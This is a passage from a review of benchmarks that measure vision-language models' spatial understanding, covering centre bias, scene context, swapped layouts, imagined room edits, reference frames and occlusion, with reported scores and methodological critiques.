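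The proposed cause is in the last step of CLIP's image processing. CLIP cuts a picture into square patches and computes features for each one. In the versions Chew and colleagues analysed, an extra element called the class token then summarises the patches by taking a weighted average of their features. The weights are called its "attention". CLIP compares only this summary with the text.

Chew and colleagues expressed each summary as a combination of a few concept words. For a photograph of a dog on a table, "dog" had the third-highest weight. When the dog was at the edge of the picture, "dog" was no longer among the top words. In another photograph, the class token attended mostly to the table, while other parts of the network still attended to a bottle and a socket. They conclude that CLIP detects off-centre objects but loses them when it forms the summary. The evidence for this step is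 mainly example pictures.

Their correction changes the class token's attention in the final layer. If $A_{0,0}$ is the attention it pays to itself and $A_{0,j}$ the attention it pays to patch $j$, they set

$$\tilde A_{0,0}=0,\qquad \tilde A_{0,j}=\frac{A_{0,j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}A_{0,k}}.$$

This correction raised off-centre accuracy on What'sUp by an average of 8.9 points across four models, with gains from 0.6 to 17.3. However, the formula divides every patch's weight by the same number, so the edges gain nothing relative to the centre. Accuracy on centred objects rose too, and the average gap between centred and off-centre accuracy shrank only from about 36 to 32 points. On GRID, the gap barely changed, from 3.45 to 3.43 points. The correction seems to improve CLIP's summaries somewhat in general, without removing most of the centre bias.

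Chew and colleagues also had a detector draw red boxes around the objects. Across all 17 models, the boxes raised accuracy on What'sUp by 7.7 points for off-centre objects but lowered it by about 7 points for centred ones. On GRID, they lowered accuracy for both.

These results may not carry over to VLMs that contain CLIP, because models such as LLaVA usually pass the features of individual patches to the language model instead of the class token. The results also don't establish how these models encode position internally.

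### Changing one property at a time

*BYO-Eval* (Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni, 2025) describes a method modeled on an eye examination. A tester chooses which properties of a scene to vary and fixes the rest, and a program renders every combination in Blender. To study counting in blurry pictures, for example, the tester might combine one to four objects with five levels of blur and render each combination five or ten times. The camera and the objects' locations stay the same, so a drop in accuracy must come from the number of objects, the blur or both.

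In June 2025, Arnould and colleagues tested eight models on chess and poker scenes. When asked for the position of one piece on a 4 by 4 board, GPT-4.1-mini was right 98% of the time, GPT-4.1 83% and Llama-4-Scout 29%. Llama-4-Scout repeatedly gave rows and columns that the board did not have, probably because it treated it as a standard 8 by 8 board. Its average error was 2.63 squares, slightly worse than the 2.5 expected from naming a random square on the board.

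GPT-4.1 and Llama-4-Scout did worse when a playing card was in the middle column of a 3 by 3 grid, which is another reason not to assume that models always do best in the centre. But the chess test had only 50 pictures for 16 squares, about three per square, which is too few to map accuracy by position reliably.

Arnould and colleagues tested whether rendered scenes are a fair substitute for real ones by photographing or otherwise recreating 80 of their chess scenes, with one to eight pieces, as real images. For six of the eight models, the average counts on real and rendered images had a correlation above 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any model that gives higher counts for more pieces will show a strong correlation, even if its errors on real and rendered boards differ.

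### Expected and unexpected settings

Llama-4-Scout's answers about the small board suggest that what usually appears in a scene can override what is in the picture. This is not always a mistake, because if a small object on an office desk is too blurry to identify, "computer mouse" is a better guess than "toy train".

Probability theory gives a rule for how much the setting should count. If an object looks the same in any room, then

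$$\frac{P(\text{train}\mid\text{view, office})}{P(\text{mouse}\mid\text{view, office})}=\frac{P(\text{train}\mid\text{office})}{P(\text{mouse}\mid\text{office})}\times\frac{P(\text{view}\mid\text{train})}{P(\text{view}\mid\text{mouse})}.$$

Suppose computer mice are 100 times as common as toy trains on office desks. If a blurry view fits a train ten times better than a mouse, the odds are still 10 to 1 in favour of a mouse. A clear view might fit a train 10,000 times better, which makes the odds 100 to 1 in favour of a train. The setting should therefore matter much less as the view gets clearer.

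Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, varied how well an object fit its setting and the quality of the view. They took 1,862 photographs without people or animals, erased one object from each, and used an image generator to put a new object of similar real-world size in its place. The new object had low, medium or high relatedness to the scene, which they measured by comparing word vectors for the object and the scene type. For instance, a large piece of ham might replace a laptop in an office. As a control, they also replaced objects with others of the same kind, such as one laptop with another.

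Six models from the Kosmos-2, Molmo, xGen-MM, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL families then had to name the object at a marked location. Average accuracy was about 80% for the original objects and for replacements of the same kind, about 50% for different objects that suited the scene well, and about 40% for objects with medium or low relatedness to the scene.

The control makes it unlikely that image editing alone caused the drop from 80% to 40%. But three-quarters of that drop also occurred with new objects that suited the scene, so a poor fit with the scene can explain closer to 10 points than to 40. Some of the new objects may be harder to name, or the generator may draw them less well, and LLaVA, not people, checked that each one was recognisable.

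Adding random noise to the pictures gives clearer evidence about how models use context. When Merlo and colleagues put half-strength noise on the target, accuracy fell to about 50% on the original objects and almost to zero on all the new kinds of object. With full-strength noise on the target, models named the original objects better if the background was left clear. These results are consistent with models guessing what usually belongs in the scene when they can't identify the object.

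Background noise had the opposite effect on objects that didn't belong in the scene. The more noise Merlo and colleagues added around such an object, the more accurately the models named it, although accuracy stayed near 40%. Since the noise didn't cover the object itself, the surroundings must have been interfering with recognition.

Merlo and colleagues looked more closely at LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, the smallest of the six models, and repeated the analysis on VISIONS, a set of 1,136 unedited photographs of scenes where researchers had placed objects that did or didn't belong. In both sets, the model paid more attention to objects that didn't belong, even when it named them incorrectly. At least some of its errors therefore occur after it has detected that something is there, although attention is only indirect evidence of what information a model uses.

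### Missed and invented objects

A model can also make mistakes when asked whether an object is in an image. It can miss an object that is present, which is more likely if the object is unusual for the scene, or report an expected object that is absent. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) designed the questions in *ORIC* to cause both errors. They wrote 1,000 questions whose answer is "yes" and 1,000 whose answer is "no", using 1,000 photographs from COCO, a large dataset of labelled everyday scenes.

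The "yes" questions are about smaller objects that are in the photograph but that GPT-5, given the names of the larger objects, judged unlikely to be there. The "no" questions are about absent objects that CLIP picked as the best fit for the most similar other photograph. A manual check of 300 questions found errors in 2%.

The study first appeared in September 2025, and a revised version added newer models. Separating the two kinds of question shows how differently the models fail:

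| Model | Present objects missed | Absent objects invented |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.5% | 15.3% |
| InternVL3-9B | 28.5% | 17.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 18.4% | 31.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 18.5% | 32.4% |
| GLM-4v-9B | 61.8% | 8.4% |

(The paper's figure for GPT-5 on absent objects implies 11.4%, but this is inconsistent with its other figures for the model, which give 13.4%.)

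A model can reduce one error by answering "yes" more or less often, but this increases the other. Of the models in the table, GLM-4v-9B invented the fewest objects, largely because it answered "yes" to only 23% of the questions. GPT-5 may also be at a disadvantage, because Li and colleagues chose the questions whose correct answer is "yes" because they contradicted its predictions.

To isolate the effect of the setting, one experiment changed only the object in 50 ordinary questions from POPE, an earlier test based on COCO photographs. For a photograph of a baseball field, "Is there a baseball bat in the image?" became "Is there a vehicle in the image?" The correct answer to both is "yes". The accuracy of four models, including GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-8B, fell from 96–100% to 56–60%.

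Li and colleagues argue that visual difficulty can't explain this drop because the photographs are identical. But the objects differ, and a vehicle in the background may be smaller, blurrier or more hidden than a bat in the foreground, which would make it harder to find even if it belonged there.

Their comparison by size is more informative. GPT-5 found 94.3% of the large objects in POPE and 84.3% of those in ORIC. For small objects, the figures were 78.2% and 67.9%. So POPE and ORIC still differ by about 10 points when objects are in the same size group. Li and colleagues conclude that the setting, rather than size, is the main cause of the errors. Yet the difference between large and small objects was greater, at about 16 points in both POPE and ORIC. The size groups are also broad, as the largest medium-sized objects have 16 times the area of the smallest. Because ORIC deliberately selects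 smaller objects, its objects may be smaller than POPE's even within the same group.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 similar questions about other photographs, which helped a little. The model then missed 24.1% of present objects, down from 25.5%, and reported 10.2% of absent objects as present, down from 15.3%.

### Ten questions about one scene

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*, tried to find out why a model misses an object. Each of their 124 scenes, made with an image generator, contains an unusual object away from the centre. They also edited a typical object out of each scene. They then asked ten yes/no questions about each scene:

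| Questions | Object | Picture | Statement before the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unusual, present | Whole scene | None |
| 3 | Unusual, present | Whole scene | The user suspects, believes or is certain that it is absent |
| 4 | Typical, absent | Whole scene | Four matching levels of pressure |
| 1 | Unusual, present | Cropped to the object and its neighbours | None |
| 1 | Unusual, present | Cropped to the object | None |

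The statements are claims in the text, though Wang and colleagues call them "contextual priors". They test whether a model's answer will contradict a user, and they leave the scene unchanged. Only the cropped pictures change what surrounds the object.

If a model misses a kettle in the whole scene but finds it in the close crop, it can recognise the kettle but failed to find it among everything else. If it misses the kettle in both, the problem is more likely to be recognition. The intermediate crop, which includes the neighbouring objects, removes most of the room but keeps the clutter around the kettle. Most models missed fewer objects as the crop became tighter.

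Cropping an image around an object removes the unusual setting, but it usually also makes the object larger in the model's input. If a model finds a kettle only in the crop, the room may have caused the earlier miss, or the kettle may have been too small in the full image. To separate these explanations, a tester could paste the kettle at the same size onto a plain background and into rooms where it does and doesn't belong.

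Wang and colleagues summarise each model with two scores. "PerceptionAbility" is the average share of present objects that the model finds in the two crops. "PriorRobust" is 100 minus the average error on the eight whole-scene questions, with less weight on the weakest and strongest levels of pressure. In April 2026 they reported:

| Model | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7 | 91.5 |
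| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 89.1 | 8.4 |

Every cropped picture contains the object in question, so a program that always answered "yes" would have a PerceptionAbility of 100. InstructBLIP-7B, a model from 2023, scores higher than GPT-5.2 on this measure, but it may not perceive objects better. Adding crops without the object would fix this problem.

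The newer models differ in the kind of error they make. Over all ten questions, GPT-5.2 found present objects 80.5% of the time, and 97.6% of its "yes" answers were correct. Gemini 3 Flash missed fewer objects, finding them 92.5% of the time, but only 90.5% of its "yes" answers were correct.

Flaws in the edited pictures don't seem to explain why the models reported objects that weren't there. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between visible traces of editing and these errors in the ten open models they checked. They also report similar trends on 50 edited real photographs.

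### When using context is reasonable

An object's position on a plain background gives no information about its colour or shape, so a model whose accuracy depends on position in such a test is not robust. The success of robot policies can also depend on position. Photographs are harder to judge because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. A model that describes a photograph as "a chair" and omits a pot at the edge has given an incomplete answer, but a person might give the same one.

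For surroundings, the comparison has to separate how hard an object is to recognise from how well it fits the scene. One way is to put each object in both settings. Suppose a model has these accuracies:

| | In an office | In a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 90% | 80% |
| Ham | 50% | 60% |

In the office, the laptop scores 40 points higher than the ham. But the ham is also harder to recognise than the laptop in the kitchen, where the ham belongs. The effect of context is only 10 points, which is how much better each object is recognised in its usual setting.

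A tester can then repeat the comparison with increasing noise on the object. If the model uses context sensibly, the 10-point effect should almost disappear when the object is clear and grow as the object becomes harder to see, at least until the model can no longer find it. An effect that persists on clear objects is a failure. The best evidence of such a failure in these studies is the interference that Merlo and colleagues found on objects without noise, but some of their generated objects may have been unclear even then. Showing people the same pictures would help settle this.

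ORIC and DO-Bench accept only "yes" or "no", so a model that can't make out an object has to guess, and guessing from the setting is sensible. With a "cannot tell" option, testers could distinguish a forced guess from a confident mistake. Even a sensible guess can be unacceptable if it misses a dangerous object. A camera that checks a kitchen for hazards should report a blurry orange shape on the worktop as a possible fire, even though most such shapes in kitchens are something else.

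## Layout changes that should change the answer

A model that ignores where objects are can pass every test in which the layout changes but the correct answer stays the same. To detect this, a tester has to make a change that reverses the correct answer, then check whether the model's answer reverses too.

### Swapping two objects

Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, changed the correct answer in two ways. For a question such as "Is the blue square to the left or right of the green triangle?", they either swapped the positions of the two shapes and repeated the question, or kept the picture and asked where the triangle is relative to the square. Both changes turn a correct answer of "left" into "right". The first tests whether the model follows the objects' locations, and the second tests whether it keeps track of which object the question is about.

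Their synthetic scenes have two or three coloured shapes in a 3 by 3 grid on a white background. For real scenes they used What'sUp, the photographs of small objects around furniture that also revealed CLIP's trouble with off-centre objects. They scored the pairs by paired accuracy, which they call consistency.

In September 2026 they reported results for ten open VLMs. Five of them (InternVL3.5-8B and 14B, Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B, and Pixtral-12B) were perfect on the synthetic pictures, for single questions and for both kinds of pair. No model was perfect on the photographs. These are some of the scores, in percent:

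| Model | Synthetic, single questions | Synthetic, swapped pairs | Photographs, single questions | Photographs, reversed questions | Photographs, swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 96.3 | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 100 | 94.3 | 89.2 | 88.5 |
| Pixtral-12B | 100 | 100 | 84.5 | 72.9 | 70.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 99.2 | 96.7 | 88.9 | 81.0 | 78.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.6 | 85.4 | 75.2 | 72.6 |

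Pixtral's errors on the photographs are mostly contradictions. The gap between its accuracy and its paired accuracy on reversed questions implies that it answered exactly one question correctly in about 23% of pairs and neither in 4%. Because the two correct answers are opposites, getting only one right usually means giving the same answer to both.

The most extreme results came when Song and colleagues tested the VLMs' language models alone, with a written description of each synthetic scene instead of a picture. Two sizes of Vicuna, the language model in four of the LLaVA models, nearly always replied "left" or "above". They scored 50% on single questions and 0% on both kinds of pair. With the picture, those four LLaVA models scored 91 to 98% on single questions and 80 to 96% on swapped pairs, but with the written description instead, they scored only 55 to 57% on single questions.

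### How a swap reaches the answer

Song and colleagues then traced what happens inside LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B when two objects trade places. These models treat the picture and the question as one sequence of tokens, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token. Using a technique called activation patching, the researchers ran a model on a scene and on its swapped version, copied the numbers for chosen tokens from the first run into the second at a single layer, and checked whether the model went back to its first answer.

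Copying the picture's tokens brought back the first answer in the early and middle layers. Copying the tokens for the two objects' names in the question also worked in the middle layers, and copying the last token before the answer worked in the late layers. Location information therefore seems to pass from the picture to the objects' names and then to the answer. Copying only the picture tokens that show the two objects had a much weaker effect than copying all the picture tokens, so the models probably also store an object's location outside the patches that show it.

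A second experiment changed the location information directly. For each position, Song and colleagues averaged the numbers at an object's name over many scenes, after subtracting what was typical of that object. They call the result a location ID. They could then leave the picture alone and edit the numbers $h$ at each name as if the objects had traded places:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,(\mathrm{ID}_{\text{new position}}-\mathrm{ID}_{\text{old position}}),$$

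where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. At the most sensitive layer, this switched the answer in 75.0% of cases for LLaVA, 93.8% for InternVL and 87.5% for Pixtral. Random edits of the same size did far less. This is better evidence than an attention map, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the answer followed.

Strengthening a separate signal for which of the two objects the question is about raised Pixtral's paired accuracy on one part of What'sUp from 69.1% to 72.3% for reversed questions and from 67.3% to 70.5% for swapped objects. InternVL was already above 94% on both and barely changed.

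The patching experiments used only pairs on which the model favoured the correct answer both times. They show how a swap affects the answer when the model is right, but not at which stage Pixtral loses the information about the swap on the photographs it gets wrong.

### Noticing that a room has changed

With two shapes on a white background, the change is obvious and the new answer follows directly from it. A model can fail in more ways in a furnished room. Suppose someone moves a lamp from one end of a sofa to the other. A model given pictures from before and after may not detect the move. If a user describes the move in words, the model may get the lamp's new position wrong. It may also locate the lamp correctly but answer "left" because the lamp is on the left of the picture, when the question was about the left of a person sitting on the sofa.

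*Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests the first of these abilities. Each of its 1,000 questions has four rendered views of a room from different angles. One view shows the room after an edit, and the model has to pick it out. With only two views, the model could at best detect that they were inconsistent, because either might be the edited one.

Some of the unaltered views are chosen to mislead. In one question, a basketball is missing from two of the four pictures. One shows the spot where the ball should be, so the ball has been removed, while in the other that spot is out of frame. To keep the questions fair, the edited view and at least two of the others must show the evidence clearly, and human reviewers checked every question.

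In October 2026, Cao and colleagues reported these accuracies, in percent, for GPT-6 Astra Pro and five other VLMs (GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5):

| Edit | Questions | GPT-6 Astra Pro | Other five VLMs | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects trade places | 101 | 92.1 | 22.8–58.4 | 97.0 |
| An object's identity, shape or appearance changes | 101 | 83.2 | 15.8–56.4 | 97.0 |
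| The whole room is mirrored | 101 | 64.4 | 19.8–24.8 | 95.0 |
| An object disappears | 101 | 61.4 | 22.8–42.6 | 98.0 |
| An object moves | 250 | 27.2 | 12.0–16.0 | 71.6 |
| An object turns by 30 to 90 degrees | 346 | 7.2 | 5.2–9.5 | 76.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 39.7 | 14.3–24.2 | 83.3 |

The overall score depends heavily on the mix of edits, since 60% of the questions involve moved or turned objects. If each kind of edit counted equally, Astra would score about 56% and people about 89%.

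On turned objects, all six models score far below the 25% that random guessing would give, so something must be drawing them to the wrong picture, probably the misleading views. Cao and colleagues also used 17 image encoders to pick the picture least similar to the other three. The encoders scored only 17 to 22%, so the view that looks most different is usually not the edited one. The researchers designed the misleading views after studying the errors of five VLMs, so the models' scores should be lower than they would be on four ordinary snapshots of a room.

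In an earlier experiment on 100 development questions, the researchers replaced the misleading view with a clear frontal view of the unedited scene. Astra then found every swap and every missing object, and its score on moved objects rose from below 30% to above 60%. Four of the other models reached at least 80% on swaps, missing objects and changed objects. Most of the failures on missing and changed objects therefore come from difficulty determining, from several angles, which difference is real, rather than from an inability to detect the difference. The experiment left out turned objects, where the models' results are worst.

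Camera movement makes this decision difficult because it shifts every object in the picture, even when nothing in the room has moved. Cao and colleagues tested Astra on 100 selected questions with detailed advice on how to compare the views, both with and without the exact position and direction of each camera. The camera data raised its accuracy from 40% to 61%. Nearly half of the gain came from questions about moved objects, where correct answers rose from 4 to 14 out of 20. For turned objects, they rose from 3 to 7 out of 18. So Astra can detect many moves when it is told where the cameras were, but judging which way an object faces remains hard.

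Models can also choose correctly by luck. Human reviewers read the explanations for all 1,368 correct choices the six models made on the full test and found that 404 of the explanations gave no valid evidence. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest on turned objects, at 9.5%, but its score drops to 1.2% if only correct choices with valid explanations count.

### Working out the result of a move

If the question describes the change, the model doesn't have to find it. *MindEdit-Bench* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) contains such questions about smartphone photographs of 120 private rooms, with three photographs per question. One question asks where a nightstand would be relative to the sofa if someone moved it 3.5 metres towards the camera. No photograph shows the result, so the model has to infer it. Each question has 8 to 24 options, which makes a lucky guess unlikely.

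Only two of the six tasks involve an edit. Their July 2026 results for 15 VLMs, in percent, were:

| Task | Guessing | Average VLM | Best VLM | People (majority of three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the closest pair of objects | about 9 | 30.6 | 58.0 | 97.0 |
| Say how the camera moved | about 7 | 20.0 | 40.2 | 91.1 |
| Locate an object from an imagined position, using one photograph | about 4 | 11.8 | 31.3 | 88.0 |
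| The same, using several photographs | about 6 | 8.3 | 20.0 | 85.7 |
| Locate an object after an edit | 6.7 | 20.1 | 36.9 | 80.8 |
| Choose the edit that makes an object appear in or disappear from another view | about 10 | 19.7 | 40.2 | 87.0 |

Yu and colleagues advise against ranking the tasks by difficulty, because the number of options varies and their filters removed borderline cases. Comparisons within a task are safer. The models located an object correctly 21.8% of the time when the edit moved it in a straight line, and 13.5% of the time when the edit moved it around another object by a quarter turn or more. The gap was also 8.3 points when the task was to choose an edit. Both kinds of edit start from the same sort of photograph and use the same answer format, so the extra difficulty probably comes from working out the turn.

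The models were also less accurate when the answer was directly towards or away from the camera (7.4%) than when it was directly left or right (18.0%). Yu and colleagues attribute this to difficulty with depth. However, accuracy was highest for diagonal answers (24.3%), which also require depth, and a tendency to choose diagonals would produce the same pattern. The camera-motion task better supports their explanation, since the models recognised 39.0% of sideways movements but 29.4% of forward or backward ones.

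On the hardest task, which asks about making an object appear or disappear, some models rarely chose a specific answer. SenseNova-SI-1.1, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B with extra spatial training, chose "none of the above" on 95.1% of the questions. That option is correct 14.2% of the time, and the model scored 12.4%, so always choosing it would have given a slightly higher score.

The main scores may underestimate some models, because the prompt required a single letter with no reasoning. When Yu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 reason step by step, its accuracy rose from 15.3% to 27.7% on locating an edited object and from 17.2% to 40.8% on choosing an edit. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, the best model overall, did not improve on either task. Even with reasoning, every model they tried was about 45 points or more below people on both tasks.

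A wrong answer about an imagined move may simply mean that the model misread the original room. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SpaceCast-Bench*, therefore included questions with no edit. They took 182 rooms that other researchers had scanned in 3D, so a program could move, orbit or remove an object in the scan and recompute the correct answer. Their 3,862 questions have three levels:

- **Static.** Nothing changes, and the model reports a relation in the room as it is.
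- **Local.** One object moves, circles another or disappears, along with anything resting on it. Some questions ask whether an object would come into view if the one in front of it were gone.
- **Global.** The entire room turns around the camera by 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

The edit changes the correct relation in 2,217 of the 2,494 questions that include one. A model that ignored the edits but answered perfectly for the original rooms would therefore get about 11% right, which is worse than guessing.

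In October 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best overall score of 21 models, at 58.0%. People scored 87.2%, and guessing would score 25.9%. Gemini's accuracy fell from 67.1% on static questions to 45.3% on local edits, and Qwen3.7-Plus fell from 63.8% to 43.2%. Only the static level includes an easier task in which the model lists the objects that would move along with another. Without that task, Qwen3.7-Plus would still score about 60% on static questions, so most of its drop remains.

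Both models did well when the whole room turned (69.4% and 66.6%), even though this is the largest change. They may not have needed to work out the new layout to answer these questions. If the lamp is in front of the sofa and everything turns by 90 degrees, the direction from sofa to lamp turns by 90 degrees too, so a model can answer the original question and rotate its answer. But after a chair moves one metre, the model needs the original distances between objects.

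Li and colleagues also gave some of the models a written list of 3D data about the room, which raised average accuracy by 30.7 points for the proprietary models and 10.9 points for the general-purpose open models. The stronger models can evidently calculate the result of many edits from numbers, so much of their trouble must come from working out the layout from photographs. The drop on local edits is compatible with this, since a rough impression of a room may be enough to tell which object is to the left of another, but not to predict the same relation after a move.

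Showing the models an AI-generated image of the edited room helped much less. When the image came from Qwen-Image-Edit, 80.3% of the remaining errors involved a faulty image, such as one with a missing or deformed object. With GPT-image-2, the figure was 38.3%, so in most cases the model answered incorrectly even though the image was good enough.

### Left of the picture and left of the sofa

MindEdit-Bench gives the directions of its edits relative to a photograph, so a model can answer those questions from the camera's point of view. In the two tasks with an imagined position, nothing in the room moves, but the model must work out where an object would be for someone standing at a second object and facing a third. These tasks test the change of reference frame without also requiring the model to work out the result of an edit. The second has the benchmark's widest gap between people and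 the best model, at 66 points.

Li and colleagues compared three reference frames in SpaceCast-Bench. They asked for directions as seen by the camera, as seen by someone at an object's position, or as compass points on the floor plan. Accuracy in percent was:

| Model | Camera | Object | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 53.9 | 48.3 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 45.7 | 39.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38.5 | 24.0 | 38.7 |
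| Qwen3-VL-4B | 39.3 | 16.2 | 31.7 |

The object's point of view was the hardest for all four. The comparison is not perfectly even, because that column includes an extra task in which one object circles another. Still, Qwen3-VL-4B's 16.2% is well below the 25% or so that guessing gives with four options. A model that was merely unsure would score close to chance. One that kept answering from the camera's point of view would score lower whenever the camera's answer was among the wrong options, although the accuracy figures alone cannot confirm that this is what happened. (The compass questions state which way the camera faces, so the model only has to convert from the picture once. That may be why the two proprietary models did best on them.)

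*MultiView-Bench* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2026) makes the intended frame of reference explicit by drawing red, green and blue axes through each rendered scene. The model sees the scene from six angles. For each axis, it must say whether a target object is on the positive side of a central object, on the negative side, or level with it. There are 27 possible answers, so a random guess is right 3.7% of the time.

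They also varied whether the target was on one of the central object's axes, on one of its planes, or anywhere nearby. In July 2026 they reported results for 15 models from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families. When the target could be anywhere nearby, accuracy ranged from 2.0% for GPT-4o to 63.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Restricting the target to an axis raised accuracy for six of the seven older models, and the average of all seven rose from 18.6% to 31.3%. The average of the eight newer models fell from 47.1% to 42.9%.

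Surprisingly, the simpler layouts were no easier for the newer models. One possible reason is that the model has to recognise that an object on an axis is exactly level with the centre in the other two directions. With free placement, exact alignment is rare, so the model usually only has to choose between positive and negative in each direction.

All eight newer models improved when they received six views instead of one, by an average of 25.5 points, while only five of the seven older models improved. From a single view, no model reached 34%.

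Zhang and colleagues split the task into steps to find where the models' reasoning fails. The models could identify the objects and describe their arrangement within one picture, but made mistakes when they had to say which way each axis pointed in the 3D scene. They also struggled when the axes pointed in unconventional directions. This suggests that they partly rely on how such axes usually look, which gives the right answer in a standard scene but the wrong one when someone turns the axes.

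## Objects partly or wholly hidden

Some questions in *SpaceCast-Bench* ask whether an object would come into view if the one in front of it were gone. More often the obstacle stays where it is, and a model has to work with what remains in view. Suppose a tree stands in front of a parked van and hides one of its wheels:

- **"What colour is the van?"** The visible part is enough.
- **"How many wheels does the van have?"** The model has to infer the hidden wheel from knowledge of vans. Someone may have removed it, but "four" is almost always right.
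- **"Is the hidden tyre flat?"** Neither the picture nor general knowledge settles this, so the model should decline to answer.

A model that gets the colour wrong has misperceived the image, while one that gets the number of wheels wrong may have misperceived the image or inferred incorrectly. A model that gives any definite answer about the tyre has failed to abstain, even if the answer happens to be correct.

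### Measuring how much is hidden

The occlusion rate is the share of an object that other objects hide from the camera:

$$o=\frac{\text{hidden pixels of the object}}{\text{pixels of the whole object}}.$$

If a van would cover 20,000 pixels in full view and a tree hides 2,400 of them, the occlusion rate is 12%. Unlike CLEVR's 200-pixel rule, this measure accounts for the object's size.

With one obstacle, the occlusion rate is one minus the visible fraction used in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*. With two, the measures can differ, because the paper calculates the visible fraction by removing only the obstacle under study. Suppose a bicycle hides another 4,000 pixels of the van, leaving 13,600 in view. The occlusion rate is now 32%. If the tree is the obstacle under study, the visible fraction is 13,600 divided by the 16,000 pixels visible without the tree, which is 85% rather than 68%.

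### O-Bench

To compute an occlusion rate, a tester has to know what the hidden part looks like. In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) therefore started with photographs of unobstructed objects and added the obstacles. GPT-4o suggested an object that could plausibly appear in each scene, and an image generator drew it on a transparent background. A program pasted it into the photograph at ten random sizes and places, and GPT-4o picked the most natural-looking version. This produced 40,000 pictures, of which 1,365 passed two rounds of human screening.

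The resulting test, O-Bench, has 4,588 multiple-choice questions. A program computed the answers to questions about overlap and occlusion rate from the outlines of the two objects. People wrote the other questions while viewing the complete object. They kept the objects' names short, because a label such as "truck with a missing front bumper" could reveal the hidden part.

In August 2025, Liu and colleagues reported results for 22 VLMs, 12 open and 10 proprietary, from the Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3, GLM-4.1V, Molmo, DeepSeek-VL2, GPT, Gemini, Claude and Doubao families. Accuracy in percent was:

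| Task | Guessing | Range of the 22 models | Gemini-2.5-Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether one named object partly hides another | 50 | 46.0–84.5 | 84.5 | 97.0 |
| Say whether an object is partly hidden, with no obstacle named | 50 | 38.5–76.9 | 76.7 | 96.7 |
| Choose the right description of the complete object | 25 | 39.6–66.3 | 66.3 | 91.3 |
| Reason from the complete object, for example to count a truck's tyres | 25 | 19.4–51.1 | 51.1 | 84.0 |
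| Choose the occlusion rate from four ranges, each 5 points wide | 25 | 17.1–32.5 | 32.5 | 79.0 |
| Average of the five tasks | 35 | 33.0–62.2 | 62.2 | 89.6 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro had the best average of the models, 27.4 points below people. The human figures come from three volunteers who each answered a different set of 500 questions. Their answers are enough to establish a large gap, but three people may not be typical, especially at estimating occlusion rates by eye.

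Many models scored close to 50% when asked whether an object was partly hidden, and a few scored well below it. Liu and colleagues found that most of the open models reported fewer than half of the hidden objects because they tended to answer "no". If more than half of the objects in the test are partly hidden, this tendency alone would put a model below 50%. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect a bias toward "no" as well as how accurately the model detects edges.

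Accuracy on the descriptions fell from 57.3% when less than 20% of the object was hidden to 36.8% when at least 40% was. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) found that robots' success rates also generally fall as occlusion gets heavier. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to fragile inference about the hidden part, but more occlusion also leaves less to infer from. People scored 91.3% overall, so most of the descriptions were recoverable, but that score doesn't show whether people's accuracy also falls on the most heavily hidden objects, which would be the fairest comparison.

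### Larger models and explicit reasoning

Liu and colleagues conclude that neither a larger model nor a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, is enough to master occlusion. Two model families stopped improving at the largest sizes. InternVL3's average rose from 46.0% with 14 billion parameters to 51.2% with 38 billion, then stayed at 51.0% with 78 billion. Qwen2.5-VL went from 42.3% (7 billion) to 48.3% (32 billion) and 47.1% (72 billion). Liu and colleagues suspect that the image encoder becomes the bottleneck. InternVL3's one large gain coincided with a much bigger encoder, but its language model also grew at the same step, so the gain can't be attributed to the encoder alone.

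Each plateau covers only about a doubling in model size, and Molmo improved from 47.1% to 51.6% between 7 and 72 billion parameters. These results show that increasing size had not closed the gap by 2025, but they are weak evidence that performance stops improving with size.

Thinking raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's score by 5.1 points, Claude-4-Opus's by 5.2 and Doubao-Seed-1.6's by 5.3, which closed between 11% and 15% of each model's gap to human performance. Claude and Doubao with thinking still scored below Gemini without it. Gemini improved most at judging whether one named object hides another (from 72.6% to 82.1%), but hardly improved at telling whether an object was partly hidden when the question named no obstacle (from 76.6% to 76.9%). This may be because reasoning helps when the question specifies what to compare, but can't recover an edge that the model failed to notice.

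### Counting behind a black box

In *CAPTURe*, Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use a regular pattern, such as a grid of cups, to infer the number of objects that are entirely hidden. They placed a black box over part of each picture, told the model that the pattern continued behind it, and asked for the total number of objects. On average, each of the 924 photographs contains 61 objects, 14 of them behind the box. Another 1,250 pictures are computer-generated and show 5 to 15 dots or squares arranged in rectangles, circles or triangles.

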